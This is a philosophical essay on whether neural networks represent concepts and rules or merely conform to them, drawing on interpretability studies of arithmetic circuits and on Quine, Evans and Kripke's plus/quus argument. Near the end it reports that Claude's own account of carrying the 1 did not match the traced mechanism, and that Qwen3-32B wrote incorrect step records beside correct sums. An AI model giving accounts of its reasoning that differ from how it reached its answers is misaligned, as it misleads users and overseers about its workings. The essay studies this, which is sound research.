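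A direction could meet both criteria and still be only a good dog detector, so a further requirement is that the network reuse it in other tasks. Engineers often adapt a network trained on one set of images to another task with little new data, which Freiesleben treats as evidence that the network has learned reliable, general features. But this doesn't show that the new task uses the dog direction. To test that, researchers could find the direction using only labelled photographs, then check whether suppressing it changes the model's answers about whether the animal needs a lead or what sound it makes. In a model that also handles text and sound, they could check whether the word "dog" and a recorded bark activate the same direction.

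Reuse also provides evidence about the fox. Suppose the photograph of the fox activates the direction and leads the model to say that the animal is somebody's pet and descends from wolves, while the words "a fox at dusk" leave the direction inactive. The direction's effects then all fit dogs, and foxes activate it only through images. This would be good evidence that the direction represents dogs and is wrong about the photograph.

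Concepts also combine. Under Gareth Evans's generality constraint, roughly, anyone who can think that the dog is asleep and that the fox is hungry can also think that the dog is hungry and that the fox is asleep. To test this, researchers could leave every description of a hungry dog out of the training data, then ask questions that require the model to combine "dog" and "hungry". They could also swap the dog and fox directions partway through a story and check whether each animal takes on the other's properties. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a well-known failure of this general kind, the "reversal curse", in which language models could handle "A is B" but not "B is A". Such failures suggest that the ability to combine concepts comes in degrees, since a model may manage some new combinations and not others.

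The remaining requirement is a role in inference. Musker and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-4 short stories about improvised objects, including a bundle of cloth on a stick, and asked whether they were mops. As with people, a fault in the object's structure or use affected GPT-4's judgements more than a fault in its intended purpose. This is evidence about how the whole model uses "mop", but Musker and Pavlick didn't claim to have found the concept inside it.

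Researchers could use an intervention to test whether the model infers some facts about dogs from others. They could raise the dog direction while the model reads about an unnamed animal, and see whether it answers that the animal has a backbone and bears live young. They could then suppress the state for "mammal". If the model infers from "mammal" that the animal bears live young, it should stop saying so but still say that the animal barks. If it still gives both answers, it may have learned each fact about dogs separately.

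## When does a network represent a rule and not merely conform to it?

A network that correctly answers 36 + 59, and every other sum anyone tries, might use one procedure for all of them or might have memorised each answer. Its outputs conform to the rule for addition either way, but the rule helps explain why it gives them only if it uses the procedure.

W. V. Quine drew a similar distinction in a 1970 article about linguistics. Behaviour *fits* a rule if the rule describes it accurately, so a falling stone fits the law of gravity. A rule *guides* someone's behaviour only if they know the rule and can state it. Quine was objecting to linguists who held that grammatical rules guide English speakers who can't state them. Two grammars with different rules can allow exactly the same sentences, in which case speakers' behaviour fits both. Quine doubted that anything could make one of them the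 grammar that guides the speakers.

His standard for guidance would exclude most networks, whatever happened inside them, because they can't state anything. Other philosophers have looked for a condition stronger than fitting a rule but weaker than being able to state it.

### Rules that no part spells out

In the 1970s Daniel Dennett reported that the designer of one chess program had said a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful to anyone playing against the rival program, but no line of its code contained such an instruction. The queen came out early because of how parts of the program worked together.

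Dennett's example of a chess program that tends to bring its queen out early shows that a system can have a rule-like habit that nobody wrote down. It doesn't show that a single mechanism produces the habit. The program might bring its queen out in one position because it scores open diagonals highly, and in another because it counts available moves.

In 1981, Gareth Evans described a way to tell whether a speaker represents a rule or merely conforms to it. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences. One theory of the language states the meaning of each sentence separately and needs 100 axioms. Another has one axiom for each name, one for each predicate and one for combining them, which makes 21. Both theories assign the same meanings, so a speaker's behaviour fits both. It would be evidence for the shorter theory if someone who learned a new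 name from a few sentences immediately understood the others that contain it, or if a brain injury left a speaker unable to understand all ten sentences with a certain name but affected no others.

Martin Davies made the idea more exact in 1987. Where the theory uses one axiom to derive the meanings of several sentences, he required a single state in the speaker that causally explains their understanding of all those sentences. A speaker with such a state tacitly knows the axiom, even if they couldn't state it and their brain contains no explicit encoding of it. A network can *embody* a rule in the same sense.

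### Why some rules have to be embodied

A network doesn't have to contain an explicit statement of every rule it follows. Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows why. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing, but he doesn't yet accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept another premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion is true. Achilles writes it in his notebook, and the Tortoise accepts it but still not the conclusion. Achilles then needs a further premise linking all three to the conclusion, and then another, without end.

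The Tortoise never makes the inference because he treats every rule of inference as one more statement to consider. A network that stored the instruction "add the last digits and carry the one" would have the same problem. Some part of it would have to read the instruction and act on it. If that part needed stored instructions too, something else would have to read those. At some point, a mechanism has to act without reading another instruction.

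A network can therefore represent a rule explicitly only if it also embodies others. To find an explicitly represented rule, researchers would look for a state or piece of text that encodes the rule and is used by other components. Editing this encoding should change the network's answers in every case the rule covers. An embodied rule has no such encoding to edit, but a single mechanism still produces the answers across many cases. In a patchwork, different mechanisms produce different answers, which together conform to the rule over some range of cases.

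### Three tests

Evans's and Davies's ideas suggest that researchers who claim that a network embodies a rule should show that a shared component explains many of the network's answers. If a network stores the 100 sums of two single digits in a table with a separate entry for each, the entry for 6 + 9 explains only one answer. But in ordinary written addition, the step that carries a 1 contributes to every sum in which a column reaches ten.

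Damage to the component should then cause errors that match its job. Losing the table entry would affect only 6 + 9. Losing the carrying step would turn 36 + 59 into 85 and 27 + 15 into 32, but 21 + 34 would still be 55.

If removing a component causes no errors, the result is harder to interpret because other components may have taken over, and researchers need to check for this. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe how the language model GPT-2 Small decides which of two people received a drink. Certain components copy the right name into the answer, but if researchers suppress one of them, backup components in later layers compensate. Queloz and Beckmann also cite Chen and colleagues (2026), who searched GPT-2 twenty times for small circuits that could perform a task alone and found several with little overlap.

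Finally, the evidence has to rule out other procedures that would produce the same outputs. This is Quine's problem of the two grammars, and the best evidence about it comes from very small networks.

### Adding modulo 113 with sines and cosines

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 55 + 71 gives 13. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it became almost perfect on the rest too.

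To find out how, the researchers examined the weights and activations. They found that the network treats each number as a position on a circle, like the hours on a clock. The number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The frequency k is the number of times the angle goes round the circle as a rises from 0 to 113. For each frequency, the calculation has three steps:

1. The network converts a and b into coordinates on the circle: cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
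2. It combines these into the coordinates of the two angles added together:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. It gives every possible answer c a score:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of 113. A full turn of the circle therefore has the same effect as subtracting 113. For 55 + 71, the angles add up to 126 steps, which is one full turn plus 13 steps.

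The network repeats this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds the scores and chooses the answer with the highest total. One frequency would be enough if the arithmetic were exact, but some wrong answer would always score almost as high as the right one. For 55 + 71, the right answer, 13, scores 1 at every frequency. The answer 21 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer totals 5 and 21 totals about 1.4.

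Several results support this account. A weighted sum of the predicted cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. The network's output depended almost entirely on activity along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, and this activity closely matched the formulas in the second step. Removing those frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The input encoding also contained a sixth strong frequency that later parts of the network hardly used, so a probe could have wrongly suggested that it was part of the procedure.

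The network passes the shared-component test because it uses the same ten directions for every pair of numbers. Its performance collapses completely when those directions are removed, which shows that it depends on them but gives little evidence about which procedure they carry out.

The network's training also shows that embodying a rule and conforming to it can occur separately. At first the network conformed on the training pairs by memorising them. The general procedure then developed gradually, so for a time the network contained a mechanism for adding but still gave wrong answers on new pairs, before its performance on them suddenly improved. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which replicated the result for modulo 113, attributes the delay to noise from the memorised answers. Performance improved once training, with a penalty that keeps weights small, had removed them. *Explaining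 grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes how to separate the contributions of memorisation and the trigonometric procedure by measuring how much of the output lies along the directions that the procedure uses.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that the trained network has gone beyond separate facts and grasped the principle that connects them. The evidence supports an embodied rule but not an explicitly represented one, because nothing the researchers found encodes the rule, or even the number 113, in a form that other components use. The number is built into the angles for all the inputs. Someone who had learned the rule in words could switch to a clock with 114 hours at once, but the network would need further training. Beckmann and Queloz allow for this limit by calling such understanding "crystallized",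 since the circuit stays fixed after training.

### The clock and the pizza

Circles inside a network don't prove that it adds angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found two procedures that both use circles. The one they call the clock adds angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described. The other, the pizza, averages the positions of the two numbers and works from the midpoint.

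An ordinary clock face shows how the pizza algorithm works. The sum 1 + 3 is 4, and the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. On a clock, 7 + 9 is also 4, and the midpoint between 7 and 9 lies in the direction of 8, directly opposite 2. All the pairs that add up to 4 have midpoints on the line that runs from 2 through the centre to 8. Every other sum has its own line. The network can therefore find the sum by identifying the line closest to the midpoint, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

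The clock procedure multiplies coordinates of a by coordinates of b, which a transformer can do through attention, the part that decides how much each position in the text draws on the others. The pizza procedure needs only absolute values, which treat opposite sides of the centre alike and are easy for ordinary units to compute. Zhong and colleagues found the clock in a transformer with normal attention and the pizza in one whose attention they had fixed at a constant value.

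For one circle, the scores for an answer c are:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both formulas favour the right answer, but the pizza formula has an extra factor, the distance of the midpoint from the centre of the circle, which weakens this preference when two numbers are nearly opposite each other. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, even though the pairs add up to 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but on a circle with frequency 1, numbers that are 29 apart have a midpoint less than 3% of the way from the centre to the edge.

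Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the procedures apart.

| Measurement | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the output's response to small changes in each input | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Distance irrelevance (lower when the right answer's score depends more on the difference between the inputs) | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left in the input encoding | 100% | 91.4% |

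The pizza network responds in the same way to a small change in either input, because it uses only their average. In the clock network, the effect of changing either input depends on the other.

In the most informative experiment, the input encoding kept only one circle. The pizza network's overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong at certain differences between a and b. The clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. If a network embodies a procedure, its errors should match that procedure in this way. The intact pizza network avoids these errors by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle needn't be nearly opposite on another.

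The researchers also tested how well each formula fit the pizza network's output scores. On each isolated circle, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation and the clock formula about 75%. If they had tested only the clock formula, its fairly good fit might have led them to conclude wrongly that the network used it.

These results partly answer Quine, because evidence from inside a network can favour one of two procedures that give the same answers. Both networks embody modular addition, in that each uses a common mechanism for different sums, but only one embodies the procedure of adding angles. Anyone who claims that a network embodies a rule therefore has to specify whether they mean the function or a particular way of computing it. The experiments can only distinguish between procedures that somebody has thought of. Small changes in design or starting weights can produce other,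 more complicated procedures, or several imperfect versions of the pizza procedure working in parallel.

### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Language models learn addition alongside everything else, so their procedures are probably not as uniform. The Anthropic researchers who traced the "DAG" circuit also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, adds 36 and 59. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) investigates the addition circuit further.

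Claude adds 36 and 59 using two paths. One path estimates the sum by combining features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" to activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit, using a feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 to activate a feature for sums that end in 5. Together the two paths lead to 95.

Neither path carries a 1. If the model chooses the number nearest to its estimate that has the right last digit, the method works as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the correct sum. When the correct sum is 95, an estimate of 89 would lead to 85, which is also the result of forgetting to carry. Researchers could distinguish the two causes by disturbing the rough path on sums that don't need a carry, such as 21 + 34, because an answer that is off by ten could then come from a poor estimate but not from a forgotten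 carry.

The last-digit feature passes a demanding version of the shared-component test, because Claude also uses it in text that doesn't ask for a sum. In one text, the model has to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which has the correct last digit for 9 + 9.

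Still, this feature covers only one combination of last digits in either order, or 2% of all pairs of two-digit numbers. Lindsey and colleagues compare such features to the memorised addition table that many people use for single digits. The evidence supports the view that the network embodies rules of limited scope, such as "numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5", and that it handles addition in general with a well-organised collection of such rules rather than a single general one.

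Queloz and Beckmann warn against dismissing such patchworks. They use the term "heuristic exclusion fallacy" for concluding that nothing sound lies behind a model's answer just because the model uses a crude shortcut. Claude's rough estimate would be unreliable by itself, but the other path makes up for its imprecision. Queloz and Beckmann are right that shortcuts can combine into a reliable method, and the clock network also needs five circles because one isn't precise enough. But all five circles contribute to every sum, whereas Claude's feature for 6 and 9 contributes nothing to 27 + 18. Reliability depends on how well the parts work together, but whether the model embodies a single rule also depends on whether the same parts are used from one sum to the next.

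The method limits how much these findings can show. As with the "DAG" circuit, the researchers traced the computation in a substitute network. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they call the published cases a biased sample.

### Heuristics or trigonometry?

Researchers have described addition in Meta's Llama 3 models in ways that seem to conflict. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models rely on a "bag of heuristics". It classifies neurons by the results or patterns they respond to, such as one that responds to results from 4 to 6. According to Queloz and Beckmann, these heuristics work only over restricted ranges of numbers, so a suitable one can be present but stay inactive. This is evidence that the models add using a patchwork of heuristics.

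*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) claims that three language models use a version of the clock. The models arrange numbers along a helix, which combines circular components with a straight one that increases with the number. They combine the helices for a and b into one for a + b. If this is right, the models implement a general procedure much like that of the small networks.

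The two descriptions may partly refer to the same components. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that track the last digit of a sum, its tens digit, or whether it is odd or even. A neuron that responds to even sums could implement an isolated heuristic, or it could help represent numbers on a circle with a period of 2, where odd and even numbers lie at opposite points.

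Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by suppressing parts of the network. Suppressing an isolated heuristic for results from 4 to 6 should affect a small group of sums. Suppressing a circular representation with a period of 10 should cause errors in the last digit across the whole range. Until researchers know which pattern occurs, they can't treat neurons with simple descriptions as evidence against a general procedure, or circles as proof of one.

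### One calculator for numbers and months

*Arithmetic in the Wild*, by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), provides the best evidence for an embodied rule in a large model. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. It does this even though it arranges the months in a circle and could in principle find the answer by moving six places round it.

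Queloz and Beckmann report that ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours all use the same 28 neurons in one layer. These neurons work with circles that have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers, rather than the periods of 12, 7 and 24 that would match months, weekdays and hours. Several periods are necessary because one circle can't always identify a number. On the circle with a period of 5, for example, 14 falls at the same point as 4, 9 and 19, but the circle with a period of 20 separates all four.

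This passes the shared-component test over an unusually wide range of questions. It also rules out a natural alternative, that the model adds by moving round the circle of months, because that would need a period of 12. The model did arrange the months in a circle but didn't use the circle to do the addition, so a researcher who had inferred the procedure from the arrangement would have been wrong.

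The rule may still be narrower than "addition". All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 fall at the same point on every circle. The circles alone can only embody addition modulo 100, so the model needs something else to track the hundreds. The evidence supports an embodied rule for decimal addition, but how far that rule extends depends on what supplies the rest of the answer. This could matter for longer sums, where language models have often made mistakes.

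*Assign and Add* (2026) applied the shared-component test to a small network that adds modulo a fixed number. The network adds either numbers in the prompt or variables assigned values there. An earlier step looks up each variable's value. The states that then reach the last layer are similar for both kinds of problem, much more so than in a comparison with shuffled examples. This is evidence that the network embodies a single addition procedure, with a separate way of finding its inputs. Patching states from one kind of problem into the other would test more directly whether the procedure is the same.

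### Looking for the carry

None of these procedures requires the carry that children learn in school. In written addition, each digit of the answer depends on the total of its column and on the carry from the column to its right:

digit = (column total + incoming carry) mod 10

In column addition, a column can produce a 9 because its digits add up to 9, or because they add up to 8 and a carry of 1 comes in. A network that only needed to record the resulting digit could use the same state for both cases.

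*The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that when language models add several numbers, their internal states cluster by the digit of the answer, and each cluster divides further by the incoming carry. This shows that the states contain information about the carry, but not that the models use it to work out the digit. A better test would change the tens column's incoming carry from 1 to 0 during 36 + 59 and leave everything else alone. If the model uses the carry as the written method does, its answer should change from 95 to 85.

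A small model may learn to represent the carry explicitly when its training problems make this useful. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained a transformer to multiply four-digit numbers, with a space before each digit of the answer. At each space, the model encodes the incoming carry and predicts the next digit. According to the paper, this is consistent with findings that large language models lack a systematic carry procedure, because their training data never forced them to learn one. The model's state at the space represents the carry, which is an intermediate result. If the model embodies the rule for carrying, it does so in the weights that produce this state and use it to predict the next digit.

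### When the stated rule isn't the rule in use

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for 36 + 59 and then how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer in this conversation and found the same rough and last-digit features as before. Claude had stated a correct rule for addition, and its answer fitted the rule, but the evidence suggests that it used a different method.

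Lindsey and colleagues think the model's ability to add and its ability to explain addition come from different kinds of learning. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training texts, whereas its circuits for adding developed because they helped it predict the right numbers. Training did not require the explanations to describe those circuits.

Queloz and Beckmann discuss a similar case from Mancoridis and colleagues (2025). GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft", but when asked, it correctly said that these words don't rhyme. A person who can explain a rule can usually also apply it and notice when someone breaks it. In a language model, a separate mechanism may support each ability.

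Quine required a speaker to know the rule and be able to state it. Claude's explanation shows that a correct statement isn't enough, because the stated rule also has to influence the answer. The stated rule might influence the answer if the model writes out each digit and carry before giving the total. Researchers could test this by altering a written carry and checking whether the total changes to match.

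Researchers could also give the model an unfamiliar written rule, such as "whenever a column reaches ten, carry 2 instead of 1". Under that rule, 36 + 59 is 205. If the model gave 205, and its other answers changed to match whenever researchers edited the instruction, the text would be an explicitly represented rule that guides the calculation. The model would still need a mechanism for reading and applying the instruction, and at some point that mechanism would have to work without further written instructions.

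## Can the facts about a network settle which rule it follows?

Experiments could distinguish the clock from the pizza because the two procedures work differently inside and fail in different ways. A more troublesome rival to addition is a different function that has given the same answers so far. Saul Kripke built his argument about rules on such a function in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* notes that he offered it as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", so it may not be what Wittgenstein thought.

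### Plus and quus

Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. In the version that Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, retells, a "bizarre" sceptic asks why the answer shouldn't be 5. Perhaps the person has always used "+" for a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

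All the person's past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. The argument also works with numbers other than 57, because everyone has some limit beyond which they have never added, and the sceptic can define quus to differ from addition only beyond that limit.

Kripke then looks for something else about the person that would make 125 the right answer. They might remember an instruction they gave themselves, such as to count out two heaps, push them together and count the result. But the sceptic can ask whether "count" meant counting, or an operation that gives the same result as counting for small heaps and otherwise gives 5. A further instruction explaining "count" would raise the same question. A feeling that accompanied the word "plus" wouldn't help either, because a feeling doesn't determine an answer to 68 + 57.

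Dispositions are a more promising candidate, since the person was disposed to answer 125 and not 5 even before anyone asked. They also look like the best candidate for a network, because its weights determine how it responds to every input it can take. Kripke argues that dispositions fail too, for two separate reasons discussed next.

In *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989), Boghossian points out that Kripke lets the person know every fact about their own behaviour, mental life and physical history, so the sceptic's argument doesn't depend on our knowing too little. If the person still can't justify the claim that they meant addition, the sceptic concludes that no fact makes the claim true. The same conclusion would follow for a network if a researcher had a complete record of its weights, activations and training, and still couldn't justify saying that it adds.

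Boghossian also thinks "rule-following" is a misleading name for the problem. Following a rule, in the ordinary sense, means trying to do what the rule requires, which is possible only for something whose thoughts already have content. Kripke's question is how anything can have conditions of correct use, and it applies to any state that supposedly has content, even one with no internal structure. So the question arises about a network's states even if the network doesn't intend anything.

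The philosopher Crispin Wright (2012) distinguishes the question of how to tell which rule I used to follow from the question of how to tell what a rule I have grasped requires of me now. The quus example raises the first question, which researchers also face when they ask which function a circuit computes.

### Finite cases and errors

Kripke first objects that a person's dispositions are finite, so they can't settle which rule the person follows. Addition has an answer for every pair of numbers, but some numbers are so long that a person would die before hearing them in full, so nobody is disposed to give their sum. A person's dispositions therefore fit both addition and a function that differs from it only for numbers that long.

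The second objection is that people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who tends to forget the carry when tired is disposed to answer 75 to 48 + 37. If "+" meant whatever function the person is disposed to compute, 75 would be correct for them, and they could never make a mistake in adding. As Boghossian explains, a word with a meaning has conditions of correct use, whereas a disposition to use it in some way implies only that the person will use it that way, not that they should. The dog direction raised the same difficulty, because the things that activate it include the fox at dusk.

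Either problem could exist without the other. A machine that lasted forever and answered every possible sum would leave no case out, but we could still ask whether a particular answer, such as 5, was a mistake. A person who never made a mistake would still leave infinitely many sums undone. The distinction matters for networks because researchers can sometimes eliminate the problem of finite cases.

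### Machines and malfunction

Kripke applied the argument to machines in a long footnote and then in a 1984 lecture, which *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reports from a transcript. He was arguing against functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. A step in a program is similar, since it can be carried out by gears or electric pulses. If functionalism is right, multiplying in one's head is running a certain kind of program, and Kripke asked what makes it a program for *multiplying*.

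One answer is that the program gives the product of any two numbers. But a brain has limited storage, so the fair comparison is with a finite automaton, and no finite automaton can multiply in general. By contrast, a finite automaton can add, because it can read both numbers one column at a time from the right and has to remember only whether to carry. Two states and a table of 200 entries, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry, are enough to add numbers of any length.

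Multiplying 1 followed by n zeros by itself gives 1 followed by 2n zeros. After an automaton reads the two 1s, it must write n − 1 more zeros and then a 1. Its input is blank during these steps, so only its state can distinguish one step from the next. If n is larger than the number of states, some state must recur before the 1 is due. From then on the automaton repeats itself and never writes the 1.

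A Turing machine has unlimited storage and could multiply any two numbers, but Kripke thought we should call it a Turing *program* because it is abstract. Every physical machine that runs the program has limited storage, sometimes malfunctions and eventually breaks down, so its outputs don't match multiplication in every case. They match "nultiplication" equally well. This function gives the product for inputs below some enormous number N and 0 for the rest.

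Kripke argues that a machine malfunctions only relative to the program it is supposed to be running, and physics doesn't determine which program that is. Burgess considers this the most important point in the lecture. Suppose a machine prints 0 when it receives a number above N. It has malfunctioned if it is running a program for multiplication, but if it is running one for nultiplication, it has worked correctly, and printing the true product would have been the fault. So we can't establish that the machine multiplies by saying that it would give the product if it never malfunctioned. Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, describes the result as a circle, in which we have to set aside a machine's breakdowns to know which function it computes, but have to know the function to tell what counts as a breakdown.

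### What a designer's intention settles

A calculator's designers can settle which function it computes. A commenter on the philosopher Edward Feser's summary of the argument mentions a pocket calculator that displays "Error" for very large sums. It could be adding and failing, or correctly computing a function that equals addition up to a limit and "Error" beyond it. Its designers can say they meant it to add and to warn the user when the total wouldn't fit. Kripke's difficulty is about objects that, in his phrase, just fell from the sky, and about brains, which no human designed.

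Trained networks fall between the calculator and the brain, because engineers set the task but don't write the algorithm. For the network that adds modulo 113, the researchers computed the correct answer for every pair, including the 70% they kept out of training. Their intention therefore settles what the network should output. For example, 68 + 57 is 125, which is 12 modulo 113, so the correct output is 12.

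Their intention doesn't extend to the network's internal parts. Nobody planned five circles, or decided that each circle should favour the right answer for every pair. If one circle gave a misleading score for some pair and the other four outweighed it, we would have no plan to consult to decide whether the circle had failed or had worked properly as part of a procedure that tolerates such scores. We can call it a failure relative to the trigonometric formulas, but the researchers arrived at those formulas by studying the network.

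A language model's developers intend even less about addition. Some of the text it learns to predict contains wrong sums. After "the Party announced that two and two make", the best prediction may be "five", although the same model should answer "four" when a user asks for the sum. The standard seems to come from what the user wants, but users can want different things. In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, Buechner (2018) asks which user gets to stipulate a computer's function and what that user would have to know, but leaves the question open.

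Perhaps training could take the designer's place, as natural selection does in teleosemantics. Feser reports that Buechner objects to this idea in the case of brains, because for any program that selection might have given us, another would have had equal survival value. For the modular network, the corresponding rival is a rule that agrees with addition on the roughly 3,800 training pairs and differs elsewhere, so its training error would be exactly as low.

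This comparison leaves out the penalty that training placed on large weights, which helps to explain why the network learned a general method instead of memorising a list of answers. The training history therefore explains more about the other 8,900 or so pairs than the training examples do. But while it explains why the network answers 12 to 68 + 57, it doesn't explain why 12 is the correct answer, because the penalty applies to large weights and not to wrong sums.

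### Running all 12,769 sums

The modular network is a good test of Kripke's argument because a researcher can run all 12,769 of its possible inputs, leaving no untested pair on which a sceptic could claim that a rival rule differs. Consider a version of quus for this network that gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 for every other pair. It differs from addition modulo 113 on 9,413 of the pairs. If the network gives the right answer every time, no rule that differs from addition modulo 113 on any pair describes its outputs. If it gets a few pairs wrong, the complete table of outputs shows which ones.

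Kripke's distinction between a program and a machine can be applied to networks. Considered as a list of weights and a set of arithmetical operations, a network is an abstract object, and its answer to each pair follows by calculation. The computer running it could behave differently tomorrow, because a chip may overheat or a stored weight may change. But engineers built the computer to run whatever file it receives, so if its output doesn't match the weights, we can fairly call that a hardware fault.

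So for this network the problem of finite cases has gone. Two other matters remain open.

One is how to read the symbols. The network receives and produces 113 arbitrary tokens, and the researchers read token 1 as the number 1, token 2 as 2, and so on. But we could instead read token k as the remainder of 4ᵏ after division by 227. The first few tokens then have these values:

| Token | Usual reading | Alternative reading |
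|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 64 |
| 4 | 4 | 29 |

Given tokens 1 and 3, the network produces token 4. On the usual reading, it has added 1 and 3. On the alternative reading, token n stands for 4ⁿ modulo 227, so the network has multiplied 4 by 64 to get 256 and subtracted 227 to get 29, the number that token 4 stands for. Both readings fit all 12,769 pairs, because multiplying two powers of 4 adds their exponents, and the powers of 4 modulo 227 repeat every 113 steps, as the numbers modulo 113 do. Looking inside the network doesn't help us choose between the readings, because its circuit combines rotations of a circle, which is a way of doing either task.

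However, no fixed reading of the symbols that gives different tokens different values can turn the addition table into quus. Each row of the addition table contains all 113 answers once, whereas every row of the quus table from 57 onwards contains only 5. To find quus in this network, someone would have to read the same output token differently depending on the question. That kind of unrestricted mapping makes nearly any algorithm appear in any network. Kripke's sceptic therefore has much less room to reinterpret the rule here than with a person, although he still has some.

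It is also unclear what counts as a fault. Suppose the network gave wrong answers to exactly three pairs. The table would show that its outputs match addition modulo 113 with three exceptions. We could say that the network adds and makes three mistakes, or that it computes the function with the exceptions and makes none. Further tests couldn't decide between these descriptions, because the table already covers every pair. The mechanism would provide some evidence. If the circles that produce the other answers also operate on these three pairs and narrowly miss the sum, the three look like failures of a general method. If a separate component intervenes for just those three, they look like something training put there. Neither finding would settle the question, because a method can have exceptions built into it and a separate component can be a defect. The researchers would call the three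 answers mistakes because they wanted the network to add.

### Addition without an upper limit

Nobody can run every sum through a language model, since there are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of numbers with up to 20 digits alone. The model's context window also limits how long a sum it can take in, whereas the two-state automaton can read digits indefinitely. Any claim that the model computes addition over all numbers therefore covers sums it will never be given.

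In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use* (October 2026), Barman, Naim and Asher apply Kripke's argument to how researchers test such models. They argue that a model's training data is like a person's finite history of using "+". Good performance on new examples only lengthens that history, so it doesn't establish that the model has acquired the rule. They add that a system that had acquired the rule should cope with longer numbers or get gradually worse, whereas the performance of one that had learned regularities of its training data might collapse.

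Researchers trained six open language models to add numbers with up to n digits, using 50,000 examples for each model. They then tested the models on longer numbers and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model | n | Up to n digits (%) | 1–2 digits more (%) | 3–4 digits more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 | 30.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| OPT-125M | 6 | 36.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
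| SmolLM-135M | 6 | 94.67 | 15.85 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 94.44 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | 76.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 | 98.60 | 13.60 | 2.29 |

GPT-2 and OPT hadn't learned to add reliably even within range, so their scores of zero aren't very informative. The drops for SmolLM, Llama and Lucie are more striking.

Better number encodings helped but didn't eliminate the drop in accuracy on longer numbers. With an extra signal carrying each number's value, Lucie scored 33.55% on numbers one or two digits too long and 8.18% on numbers three or four digits too long. The largest gain on these longest numbers came from an "Abacus" encoding, which marks each digit's column. It raised Qwen3-0.6B from 0% to 34.20%, although it doesn't help with carrying. Barman and colleagues accept that longer addition is therefore possible for such models.

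They also gave larger models the rule in the prompt. The models had to add one column at a time, write down the state of the calculation after each step, and then give the sum. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% on five-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit numbers, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82% to 0%. Even at five digits, only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct sums came with a correct record of the steps. When it added 55,900 and 40,560, it wrote zeros in the column of results at every step and ended with a state that would return 100,000, but then gave the correct answer, 96,460. Like Claude's account of carrying the 1, the written steps seem to have had little to do with how the model got most of its correct sums.

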